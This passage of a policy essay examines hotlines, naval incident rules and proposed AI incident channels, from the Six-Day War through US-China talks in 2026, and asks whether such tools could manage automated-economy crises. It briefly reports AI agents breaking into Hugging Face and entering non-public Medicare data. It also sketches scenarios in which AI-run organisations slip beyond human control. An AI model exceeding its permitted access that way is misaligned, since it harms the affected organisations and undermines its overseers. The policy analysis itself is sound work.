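The two governments first used the link in a crisis on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. President Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, exchanged about 20 messages in six days. On 8 June, Israeli forces attacked the Liberty, a US intelligence ship, apparently by mistake, and American carriers sent aircraft towards it. Soviet officers watching the carriers could have concluded that the United States was joining the war. About three hours after the attack began, Johnson told Kosygin over the link that the aircraft were going only to investigate. Kosygin passed this on to Egypt.

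The message dealt with the kind of misreading that causes inadvertent escalation, though nobody knows what Soviet forces would have done without it. The link also carried threats. On 10 June, Kosygin warned that Moscow might take military action if Israel did not stop its advance into Syria, and Johnson moved the US Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. The fighting ended that day. Simon and Simon (2017) argue in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* that Moscow used the link much more broadly than the two governments had intended in 1963.

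The two governments used the link again during the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, but not for the most dangerous message of that war. On 24 October the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, warned that he might send troops to the region without the United States. His ambassador read the text to Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, by telephone. Within about two hours, Washington had put its forces around the world on a higher alert, but it did not send a written reply until the next morning. The hotline was working, but American officials also wanted to impress Moscow with the alert, which included bombers.

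### Rules for ships that meet at sea

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships regularly pointed guns at each other or cut across each other's paths, and aircraft flew low over the other side's decks. In May 1967 a US destroyer, the Walker, collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. The navies negotiated rules, and the two governments signed them as the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972.

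The agreement required commanders to stay out of each other's formations and to keep surveillance ships far enough away to avoid collisions. It banned them from staging mock attacks or shining searchlights onto a ship's bridge. Each navy had to signal its intentions when ships were close together and give three to five days' notice of dangerous activities at sea. Naval attachés would exchange information about collisions, and the navies would meet every year to go through their complaints. The agreement set no minimum distance and no limit on the number of ships, so captains had to use their judgement.

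Serious incidents between the US and Soviet navies apparently fell by more than half after the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. US officials counted over 100 a year in the late 1960s and later put the figure at about 40. If incidents occurred independently, chance alone would rarely change the annual count by more than about 25, so the drop was probably real. The agreement may not account for all of it, because relations between the two governments also improved in the early 1970s, and the US Navy decided for itself which incidents were serious. But the Soviet navy was growing, which should have produced more encounters. In late October 1973, during the worst nuclear crisis of the decade, nearly 100 Soviet ships and about 60 American ones shared the Mediterranean without a clash. The navies kept holding their annual meetings after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when many other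 contacts stopped.

The rules worked less well in waters where the governments disagreed about who had the right to be there. In February 1988, Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in a part of the Black Sea that Moscow claimed and the US Navy said it could legally cross.

The United States and China have similar arrangements: a forum for maritime talks since 1998 and rules of behaviour for encounters since 2014. Even so, the Pentagon said in October 2023 that it had recorded more than 180 risky intercepts of US aircraft in two years, more than in the decade before. US officials reported far fewer after the two militaries resumed regular talks that November. The rules hadn't changed, so the drop presumably came from Chinese orders to pilots. At a meeting in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, the two militaries reviewed how well they had followed the rules, according to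 China Military Online's *China, US hold annual session of 2026 Military Maritime Consultative Agreement* (2026).

### Calls that China did not take

On 1 April 2001 a US surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane made an emergency landing on the island. A direct line had linked the two presidents since 1998, but for hours US officials could not get senior Chinese officials to take their calls. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days, until diplomats agreed on a letter in which Washington said it was "very sorry". Kurt Campbell, a senior US official, later complained that hotline calls to Beijing tended to go unanswered.

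On 4 February 2023, immediately after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon requested a secure call between the two countries' defence ministers. China refused, and its defence ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

Beijing has reasons for refusing contact. Some Chinese strategists argue that a reliable hotline would make American commanders more willing to operate close to China's coast. Refusing contact is also an easy way to punish Washington for something else. In November 2024, China's defence minister declined to meet his American counterpart, and Beijing blamed US arms sales to Taiwan. *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024) described this as the first breakdown in the talks for a year. Chinese officers also cannot speak before the leadership has settled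 on a position, so the officer at the phone may be unable to say anything useful.

The seat-belt argument has some logic as a way to discourage peacetime patrols, but it is weaker as a reason to refuse communication after a collision. Once two aircraft have hit each other, refusing to talk can no longer discourage the patrol, and it leaves the other government guessing about what comes next.

### One hotline, two countries, three results

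India and Pakistan have a hotline between their directors general of military operations. On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile during maintenance. It flew for just under seven minutes and came down about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan, killing no one. India said nothing in public for two days. Pakistan complained that nobody had informed it, and according to press reports, Indian officers did not use the hotline. India at first blamed a technical malfunction, but that August it dismissed three air force officers for departing from procedure.

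According to the same reports, Pakistani officers prepared to fire a similar missile at India but held back because something about the launch looked wrong. A single, apparently unarmed missile heading for no obvious target on a quiet evening was an unlikely way to start a war. Pakistan avoided escalation without help from the hotline. The two countries had agreed in 2005 to notify each other of ballistic missile tests, but the agreement did not cover cruise missiles and could not have provided advance notice of an accidental launch.

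In May 2025 the hotline between the Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations did not prevent four days of fighting, but the two officers later used it to agree a ceasefire. India struck targets in Pakistan early on 7 May, after gunmen had killed 26 people in Indian-administered Kashmir. India's director general said that he tried to explain the strikes to his counterpart that day and that Pakistan brusquely turned him down. Drone, missile and air attacks followed until 10 May, when the Pakistani director general called at 3:35 p.m. Indian time and the two agreed to stop all fighting at 5 p.m. Each side accused the other of violations that night, but the ceasefire then held.

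How much credit the call deserves is disputed. President Trump announced the ceasefire first and said the United States had mediated it, which India denied. American officials were certainly phoning both governments. But even if Washington persuaded them to stop, two officers still had to agree on a time and relay it to their units, and the hotline was well suited to that.

### A warning about hacking

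In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to also use their nuclear risk reduction centres, which exchange arms-control notices around the clock, for messages about cyber incidents. On 31 October 2016, eight days before the US presidential election, American officials used this channel to warn Moscow against interfering with the vote, and Moscow gave a noncommittal reply. By the time of the warning, Russian intelligence had stolen thousands of emails from Democratic Party officials, and websites had been publishing them for months.

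US officials saw no major attack on voting systems on election day. The warning may have deterred one, or Russia may never have planned one. The channel delivered the message without difficulty, but its designers intended it for governments to ask about suspicious intrusions, and here there was no mistake to clear up because Russia had hacked the Democrats deliberately.

### When these tools work

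The cases suggest five conditions. They come from a handful of famous episodes, so they are a reasoned guess and not a statistical result.

Each side needs to know whom to contact on the other side, and that person must be able to stop their own forces. The Indian and Pakistani directors general of military operations could do so. Kosygin's threat in June 1967 was harder to deal with because it concerned the Israeli army, which Johnson could influence but not command.

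Both sides must also want to avoid the outcome. The most direct evidence comes from the May 2025 fighting. The same line connected the same two offices on 7 May and 10 May, but only the second conversation produced a result. In between, both governments had retaliated and had reason to fear what would follow. This condition was almost entirely missing during Russia's hacking in 2016.

The people using a hotline need a recognisable event to discuss, such as a collision or a column of aircraft leaving a carrier. Pakistan's officers could track the missile in 2022, but for some time they couldn't tell whether it was an attack, a test or a mistake.

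The parties need enough time to use a hotline. Johnson's message about the Liberty came three hours after the attack, and the ceasefire of May 2025 took effect 85 minutes after the call. But the BrahMos missile landed before anyone could plausibly have explained it over the phone.

Finally, the recipient must be able to believe the message. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 percent chance that an attack was an accident. A government that attacked by accident will always say so, but a government that attacked on purpose might say so 80 percent of the time, to gain a few hours. The explanation should therefore raise the official's estimate only to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8), or about 35 percent. Suppose instead that the other side visibly pulls back its aircraft, which it would do after 90 percent of accidents and 10 percent of deliberate attacks. The estimate then rises to about 79 percent.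 A message therefore helps most when it describes something the recipient can check. For example, Soviet crews could see that Johnson's aircraft attacked nobody on the Arab side.

### A phone call at machine speed

In the border exchange modelled earlier, each reply took 2 seconds. At that rate, there would have been time for 2,550 replies in the 85 minutes between the call and the ceasefire in May 2025. Even if the right officer had picked up at once and agreed within a minute, there would have been time for 30, and the side that fired first would have been about a minute from running out of missiles.

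Speed also damages the other conditions. An officer with full authority may still have no way to recall weapons that have lost their radio link. Staff on both sides may not know for hours whose software started the exchange, so an officer might sincerely apologise for something the other side did. Either side can claim that its system malfunctioned, but the other can't easily check, since no military will hand over its code. Speed does the least damage to the wish to avoid war, and two governments whose machines have started fighting without them may even be keener than usual to stop.

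A hotline would therefore be useful mainly in the minutes and hours afterwards, while leaders decide whether to reload the launchers, widen the war or raise the alert level of nuclear forces. This would achieve less than stopping a flash war, but it could keep a conflict that has destroyed a border garrison from going on to destroy a city.

Governments can influence the first minute of an incident only through measures they agreed on beforehand. A keep-out distance is the easiest of these to calculate, because the time it provides is the distance divided by the speed of the approaching craft or weapon. If a commander needs five minutes to understand a warning, a drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour has to stay 12.5 kilometres away. A cruise missile flying at 1,000 kilometres an hour would need 83 kilometres, and a BrahMos, at roughly three times the speed of sound, about 300. Few borders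 have room for a 300-kilometre zone. Keep-out distances therefore suit slow drones and uncrewed boats much better than missiles, and the open sea better than a land border.

Uncrewed craft already cause incidents. In June 2019, Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike but called it off, saying that 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023, a Russian fighter hit the propeller of a US drone over the Black Sea, and the drone's operators brought it down in the water. The two countries' defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day. Neither incident led to a wider conflict.

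### Horowitz and Scharre's proposals

Horowitz and Scharre's *AI and International Stability* (CNAS, 2021) contains the most detailed set of measures. Some are general, such as talks between academics and between officers, a code of conduct, and public commitments to test military AI thoroughly. Others would let governments share some information about how they test these systems without sharing the software itself. For nuclear forces, Horowitz and Scharre proposed that states promise to keep strict human control over launch decisions and not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles.

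The proposals most relevant to flash wars cover encounters between machines. Horowitz and Scharre suggested an international agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement. They also suggested visible markings for autonomous craft and areas where nobody would send them. In a Harvard International Review interview, *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, Scharre again named the 1972 agreement as a model for autonomous systems in contested areas.

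The comparison holds for verification. In 1972 each navy could see how the other's captains behaved, so neither had to inspect the other's ships or standing orders. Militaries could check an agreement on uncrewed craft in the same way, by watching whether the other side's drones kept their distance. They wouldn't need to see the code, whose secrecy makes most arms control for software so difficult.

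The 1972 rules relied on captains to judge when an approach was dangerous, but a programmer needs a number, and a rival who learns the number can exploit it. Suppose that every uncrewed boat turns away when another vessel comes within 500 metres. Fishing boats could then drive the whole fleet out of a disputed bay, and the government that lost the bay would soon change the software. A rule that let the boats hold their course, sound a warning and call for a person would be harder to abuse, but it would keep the vessels close together for longer.

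| Measure | What it would do in the first minute | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advance notice of exercises and launches | Give crews and software an innocent explanation for a contact | No use for accidents |
| Markings or lights on autonomous craft | Show that no person is steering, and perhaps whether the craft is armed | Forces lose concealment, and can mark craft falsely |
| Keep-out distances and areas closed to autonomous craft | Add time between detection and contact | Rivals disagree about whose area it is |
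| Rules for encounters between uncrewed craft | Make the other side's response predictable and milder | A rival can exploit predictable behaviour |
| Shared testing practices | Make malfunctions rarer | Hard to verify |

In the border story, advance notice would not have helped, since the wind carried the drone across the line. A marking that identified it as an unarmed patrol craft might have helped. A rule that neither side's software would treat a radar lock or jamming as an attack might also have helped, since it would have stopped the escalation at its first or second step.

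The idea is still at an early stage, and no two governments have agreed on rules specifically for autonomous craft. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, gave CNAS $100,000 to study whether an incidents agreement was feasible. The charity's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop that followed, where one participant thought people had spent more hours on such measures that day than in all the time before.

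Horowitz argues that psychology and organisational habits will affect nuclear risk more than AI technology itself, and sees this as a reason to think confidence-building measures can help. That inference seems fair when the risk comes from leaders' fear of a fast war, which better information could reduce. It applies less to a battery that has already misread a radar signal, unless officers have built an agreed measure into its software.

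### Nuclear decisions and an unsigned memorandum

Scharre told the Harvard International Review that a public promise of human control over nuclear launches was a very low bar, and that neither China nor Russia had made one. China did so on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A meeting between their defence ministers was refused within days of the Lima statement.

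The statement is short and includes no way to verify compliance. Both governments would probably have kept people in charge of nuclear launches anyway. The statement may still reassure each of them that the other has not built a system like the one in Critch's Flash War v.1a. But it doesn't apply to warning systems or to the software that advises leaders. A person who receives a false alarm and a recommended response still controls the decision, as the statement requires.

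Two years later the leaders went further, according to the American side. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from Bessent, that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A warship that shoots down missiles automatically might break the broad version, while the narrow one would not cover border drones, air defences and most hacking, where a flash war would be most likely to begin. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

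Better communication between the US and Chinese militaries has proved harder to arrange than a pledge. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible" (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (Wu, 2026) called the Chinese statement light on details. The statement also included a separate channel for AI incidents.

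US and Chinese officers then met in Washington on 2 and 3 November and discussed additional channels and ways to communicate quickly (Newsroom America, *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington*, 2026). Ten days later, a Chinese defence ministry spokesman spoke of avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation but gave no date for a signature (Global Times, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026). The South China Morning Post reported that disagreements inside the US administration were slowing the talks (relayed in Russian by Tserkovny, *The US and China are preparing a memorandum to prevent military incidents*, 2026). Negotiators hoped to finish in time for Shenzhen.

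They appear to have missed that target, since neither government had announced a signature by early December 2026. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If they do sign, the earlier cases suggest that the memorandum will change little unless Chinese officers have permission to answer a call before Beijing has decided what to say.

### Geneva, November 2026

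Treaty supporters have instead worked through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members meet in Geneva and decide by consensus. At a November 2026 conference, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol on autonomous weapons by 2028, and about a dozen states wanted it within a year, but the conference did not open negotiations.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker. By Thursday evening, delegates had added "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the draft mentioned a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone could explain, and then an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two on Saturday morning, the proposed wording was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".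 Russia reportedly objected to the verb and to the prohibitions. The final version commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling its content or legal force. Løvold plainly sympathises with the treaty's supporters, but the changes in wording support much the same account.

Supporters of a treaty argue that armies are already using these weapons and that each year of delay makes them harder to restrain. Many also consider it wrong in principle for a machine to decide to kill a person. They argue that voluntary principles do nothing to stop a government that ignores them, and that the consensus rule gives a veto to the states with the most to lose.

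Russia has argued for years that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and that states have not agreed on a definition of the term. Its delegation in Geneva reportedly said that it had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. American delegations have generally preferred non-binding guidance and national reviews of new weapons, and have argued that better guidance can spare civilians. Both governments also have an obvious military interest in keeping their options open. Scharre, who is not enthusiastic about these weapons, has said that debating a ban is impractical while the major powers refuse one, and that the best agreement is one that states actually follow.

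A treaty on autonomous weapons could reduce the risk of flash wars, even though its supporters mostly want to protect civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross, for example, has proposed limits on how long an autonomous weapon may operate and over how large an area, along with supervision that lets a person intervene in time. Such limits would reduce what Scharre calls damage potential. But a ban on machines that target people would not cover drones that fight drones or batteries that fire on radars, and those weapons are enough to produce the escalation in the border story.

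Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons may now take it to another forum, as campaigners against landmines did in the 1990s. The landmine campaign produced a strong treaty, but the United States, Russia and China never joined it. If they also stayed out of a treaty on autonomous weapons, it would not cover the forces most likely to meet each other at machine speed. An incidents agreement would need only two signatories, but they would have to be states whose forces are likely to meet.

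## Whether military crisis tools work for an automated economy

An automated economy could go wrong suddenly or gradually. In a sudden cascade, companies' software systems react to one another until payments or deliveries stop. In flash-economy drift, people lose control of the economy over a period of months. Hotlines would probably work quite well in a cascade, and central banks already have something close to them, but they are nearly useless against drift. Advance notification and inspection might do better there, provided that governments want to know what is happening.

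### Cascade and drift against the five conditions

In a hypothetical cascade, a widely used credit-rating program wrongly classifies a car-parts maker as insolvent because of a bank's maintenance outage. The company's suppliers all use the program, so they demand cash in advance. The company runs short of money and stops paying its other bills, and the program then downgrades the firms the company owes. By evening, several hundred firms in two countries have stopped paying or delivering.

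| What a hotline needs | Sudden cascade | Flash-economy drift |
|---|---|---|
| A person who can stop it | Regulators and central banks, for the firms they supervise | Nobody runs the whole network |
| A shared wish to avoid the outcome | Strong, since both countries lose money | Weak while most people are gaining |
| A recognisable event | Missed payments and stopped deliveries | None for many months |
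| Enough time | Seconds on an exchange, often days for bills | Months, with little reason to use them |
| A message the recipient can check | Payment records, or money sent | Records exist, but officials may dispute what they mean |

Outside the exchanges, a cascade usually leaves officials more time to act than a flash war does. Trades in US shares take a day to settle, and many businesses give customers 30 days to pay, so officials can often step in before a missed payment becomes a bankruptcy. They can also make their assurances credible sooner. A central bank that promises to support its banks can lend them money the same day, while a general who phones to explain that an attack was an accident can offer little proof within minutes.

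### Central banks and their emergency lines

Banks worldwide borrow in dollars, but only the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, can create them in an emergency. Under a swap line, the Fed gives another central bank dollars in exchange for the same value of that bank's currency. The foreign central bank lends the dollars to its own banks and bears the loss if one fails to repay. On an agreed date, the two central banks reverse the exchange at the original rate, and the foreign central bank pays interest.

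The Fed opened its first crisis lines of this kind in December 2007. After the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, it extended them to 14 central banks in all and removed the limits for four. Borrowing peaked at more than $580 billion that December. In March 2020, when the pandemic set off another rush for dollars, the Fed made its five permanent lines cheaper on a Sunday and opened nine temporary ones later that week. Borrowing reached about $450 billion by late May.

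Lending of this kind can make a growing cascade die out. If every dollar a firm fails to pay causes other firms to miss $1.20 in payments, the losses keep growing. If central banks cover a third of the missing payments, each unpaid dollar causes only 80 cents of further missed payments, and the total stays below five times the original shortfall. A military hotline cannot do this, because the officer who answers has nothing to lend that would make the crisis smaller.

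The permanent swap lines worked quickly because officials had settled the terms years earlier. But the Fed has none with China's central bank, and at short notice American officials can offer Beijing only information. In December 2023, Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, compared communication between the two countries' financial regulators to a military hotline. At a meeting in Shanghai in August 2024, the US Treasury and China's central bank exchanged letters on financial stability. They agreed to keep lists of people to contact during market stress or operational trouble at a financial firm.

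Regulators also rehearse for crises. In October 2014, the American and British finance ministers, central bank chiefs and other regulators practised handling the failure of a large bank that operated in both countries. In June 2019, 24 authorities from the G7 countries spent three days simulating an attack in which malware infected a component used by much of the financial industry. An exercise for an automated economy could simulate the faulty credit program instead. It would be most useful for finding out whether a bank that switched the program off could still pay wages the next morning.

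These arrangements depend on official counterparts who supervise the firms in trouble. Regulators had barely watched the trading unit of AIG, an insurer, and the arrangements worked less well when AIG needed an emergency loan of $85 billion in 2008. They would be even harder to use for Critch's DAOs, which hold a private currency called GasCoin. No central bank can create GasCoin, so a swap line could not relieve a shortage of it. Emergency lending also would not repair the software that caused the panic.

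### The US-China channel for AI incidents

In May 2026, during a summit in Beijing, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China would set up a protocol for AI safety. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), Bessent thought Washington could hold AI talks with Beijing because it was ahead in AI. Official contacts on AI safety had stopped about two years earlier.

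Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York that September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington. American officials proposed a dialogue through which either government could notify the other of AI incidents that affected national security. Bessent explained that the two leading AI powers should move "from opaque to more transparency" (Lonergan, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Chinese state media called the exchanges candid and constructive, and described them as part of consultations on economic and trade issues (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026).

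In that setting, either side could use safety talks as a bargaining chip. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) had argued days earlier that the talks needed protection from the rest of the economic contest for this reason. But for an automated economy, a treasury secretary and a vice premier may be better contacts than two generals, because their staff deal with companies and banks every day.

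The two governments agreed to the channel at the Washington summit, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but described it differently. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. The White House announced a channel for "SI incidents", short for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council announced one for "AI incidents". The difference may be only stylistic. But if American officials take "super intelligence" to mean only the most advanced systems, Beijing could expect a call about an incident involving a cheap trading program when Washington doesn't think it has to make one.

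Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that either country would be able to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He also expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping human judgment in command. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails when he agreed to the alert system in September, in case they made the United States lose its lead.

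Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November added little to this. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control, while Trump listed super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. People's Daily Online's report of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the incident channel. Trump told NBC that the leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said he would not allow strong regulations that suppressed the technology.

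Two days before the meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had explained who would staff the channel, what would count as a reportable incident, or what either side should do after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche, who warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack. It also cites Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who thought cooperation might begin with small exchanges of nonsensitive technical information.

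The channel will also depend on what companies tell their governments. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack to its agents. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Washington would have had nothing to report during those nine days, even if its channel to Beijing worked perfectly. In June, another OpenAI model had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, and Information Age reported that the Australian government was not told until September.

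Negotiators could borrow a threshold from public health. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a government must report a disease outbreak within 24 hours of assessing it if the outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it is serious, it is unusual, it could spread abroad, or it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The criteria for AI might be that a system did serious damage, behaved in a way its developer had not expected, spread beyond the first computers it reached, or affected another country. The Hugging Face attack would have met at least two of these. A new kind of broker that lowers prices would meet at most the last.

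Erica Lonergan, a political scientist, judges the channel as a confidence-building measure rather than as arms control, because it would not slow either country's AI or change the balance of power between them, and it has no means of verification or enforcement. That seems a fair standard. The channel succeeds if a single phone call keeps one government from treating a runaway hacking agent as an act of war, even if both countries go on developing AI as fast as before. But in the flash economy, the danger comes from ordinary development and trade, which the channel does not restrict.

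Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly. The military record supports them, especially the calls that Beijing left unanswered. Routine contact might also be useful in an economy, because staff who exchange figures every month learn what is normal and could notice a gradual change that would never justify an emergency call.

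Most current thinking about such channels concerns war. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes a proposal in which American and Chinese experts asked both governments to prepare for cases where AI disrupts the networks that control nuclear weapons or starts hacking on a military scale. Leaders might then have only minutes to judge whether the other side had attacked. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements may be easier to reach on AI and nuclear weapons than in other areas of AI. Both governments can at least imagine a nuclear accident and agree that they want to avoid one.

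### Four calls in a flash economy

Imagine that the channel is fully staffed, and that someone with authority answers within minutes, when Critch's story begins.

On day 60, dozens of DAOs are introducing businesses to each other and taking a commission. A worried American official calls Beijing. The person who answers could have Chinese companies barred from paying in GasCoin, and the American could ask a court to stop CoinMart from giving away its bargaining software. Together they might well stop the DAOs at this point, because the DAOs have no factories and few allies. But the caller would struggle to explain what was wrong. Even if one in 200 fast-growing business technologies ended in disaster, an official who demanded a halt every time would be wrong 199 times out of 200 and would block many useful technologies.

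The first call might come from Beijing, at around day 95, when news sites run by DAOs begin leaking accurate information about companies. Lonergan notes that China sees AI as a risk to party rule as well as to international security, so Chinese officials might report the leaks as a serious incident. An American official would probably reply that publishing facts is legal, and could not easily shut down an anonymous site.

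By day 150, the DAOs have arrangements with almost every major company, and few people outside boardrooms and intelligence agencies know it. The person most likely to call the other country is now an intelligence official, who would have to reveal that his agency was watching that country's companies. His counterpart could suspect a trick. Thorbecke reports that a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster has already warned that safety talks may be another attempt to contain China's rise. Even if the counterpart believed him, she could only order her own country's companies to drop their contracts with the DAOs. If those contracts cut costs by a tenth, foreign competitors would keep that advantage.

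In month 12, when one official calls the other, the DAOs are giving away 100,000 houses a day and robotic farms are providing free food. A one-week halt would delay 700,000 houses, enough for about 1.75 million people at 2.5 to a house. The official who answers might be able to cut off a factory's electricity, unless the factory makes its own, but could not order the factory to stop. Neither official speaks for the DAOs. They could phone a DAO directly, and it would no doubt answer at once and bargain skilfully, but it could not commit the other DAOs. By this stage, it can also predict what the officials will do next.

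The first event that a hotline was designed for comes at the start of year two, when armed drones reach heads of state. The leaders could call each other, compare what had happened and perhaps jointly refuse to give up their nuclear weapons. By then they would also have to plan how to feed their populations without the DAOs' farms.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this problem in 1980. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is hard to change. A faster phone line doesn't help much with predicting the harm or with changing the technology later.

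### Notification, encounter rules, inspection and pauses

Companies in the United States must already notify the government before a large merger, then usually wait 30 days. A similar rule could require a company to notify its regulator before it lets software commit more than, say, $10 million without a person's approval. This would give officials a record of drift as it happened, without anyone having to prove harm. The military practice of notifying the rival directly would need to change, because competitors could exploit the information. If a trader announced a huge sale, for example, others could sell first. Companies could also avoid the threshold by running 20 agents with $9 million each, so the rule would have to add up everything one owner controls. That would be hard with a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), because its owner is difficult to identify.

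Rules for encounters are well suited to stopping a cascade. Companies could agree that their software will identify itself as automated, give the name of a responsible person, and stop for human approval before doing anything drastic, such as raising a price by more than 10 percent in a day. The two booksellers' programs would have had to ask for approval in the first round. The rules could also have required the credit program to check with a person before cutting off a customer that had always paid. Competition law is an obstacle, because an agreement among rivals on how their software treats prices may look like a cartel, so a regulator would probably have to write the rules. Such rules do little about drift, since the firms in Critch's story hardly ever clash, and they might even speed it up by making dealings between machines smoother.

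Inspection may work better on companies than on armies. Bank examiners, tax auditors and securities regulators can demand records under domestic law, which is how the SEC traced Knight Capital's losses to one server. To detect drift, inspectors would have to check who makes a company's decisions as well as whether it is solvent. In the earlier illustration, a firm hands over 10 percent of its staff's remaining decisions each month without anyone inside noticing. An inspector who examined 400 randomly chosen decisions a month would detect the change, because the share made by people would fall from 90 to 81 percent between the first and second months, and chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than 5 points.

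Firms would learn to pass such an inspection. An employee who approves 500 contracts an hour spends about seven seconds on each, yet on paper a person has made every decision. Inspectors could counter this by recording how often employees reject the software's proposals, or by inserting a few bad contracts to see whether anyone catches them. Inspection across borders would be harder, because each government would suspect the other's inspectors of stealing trade secrets.

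An agreed pause resembles a ceasefire, and economies have survived some drastic pauses. In March 1933, President Roosevelt closed every bank in the United States for a week to end a panic, and when the banks reopened, people brought their money back. A pause for automated firms would need a list of things that must keep running, such as electricity, hospitals and food deliveries, and that list would grow as firms automated more. It would also need a condition for ending. Roosevelt reopened the banks that examiners judged sound, but there is no agreed test for whether an economy is sufficiently under human control. If the pause were meant to stop drift, a country that paused alone would lose business to those that carried on, and its own voters would feel the loss first.

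### The case for looking early

Notification and inspection don't require a crisis, which makes them the strongest candidates for use in an automated economy. Under the Vienna Document of 1990, a set of military confidence-building measures, European governments agreed to exchange figures on their armed forces every year, whether or not there was a crisis. Governments could also exchange figures on their economies, such as the share of payments that software makes without a person's approval, or the value of goods that automated firms sell only to each other. If the value of those sales doubled three times in a year, officials would have something specific to discuss well before the free houses appeared.

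Yang's *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (2026) makes the better comparison, at least for drift. A missile launch is a single event, but health authorities can recognise an unusual winter for flu because they count ordinary cases every week.

Financial regulators have built something similar. When Lehman Brothers failed, they could not quickly tell who owed it money, partly because one company might appear under several names in different records. Governments backed a worldwide system of 20-character codes, one for each legal entity that trades, only after that failure had shown the need for it. A code for each automated agent, linked to its owner, would make it possible to find out who was trading with whom.

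Firms and states both benefit from not measuring how little their staff control. A firm that measures this will have to slow down or explain itself. Even a firm that sees a danger may not act on it. In July 2007, Citigroup's chief executive, Charles Prince, told the Financial Times that things would get complicated when the music stopped, but that his bank had to keep dancing while it played. The bank needed a government rescue about 16 months later.

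Governments that report bad news can also suffer for it. In November 2021, South Africa promptly told the World Health Organization about a new coronavirus variant, later named Omicron, and within days many countries had barred travellers from southern Africa. A government that reported worrying figures about its automated firms might likewise lose investors or face restrictions from rivals. Suspicion between the United States and China would make this worse. Washington tightened its controls on AI chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists those controls among the disputes the leaders left unresolved.

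This reply is strong but not conclusive, because some parts of a government have their own reasons to monitor automated firms. Tax offices lose revenue when they can't find a firm, and labour ministries hear from carpenters who have lost their jobs. Tax authorities already make banks report on customers from other countries, and banks accept this. It may be easiest to collect figures on automated firms for tax purposes and share them with safety officials.

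### Tools built for slow change

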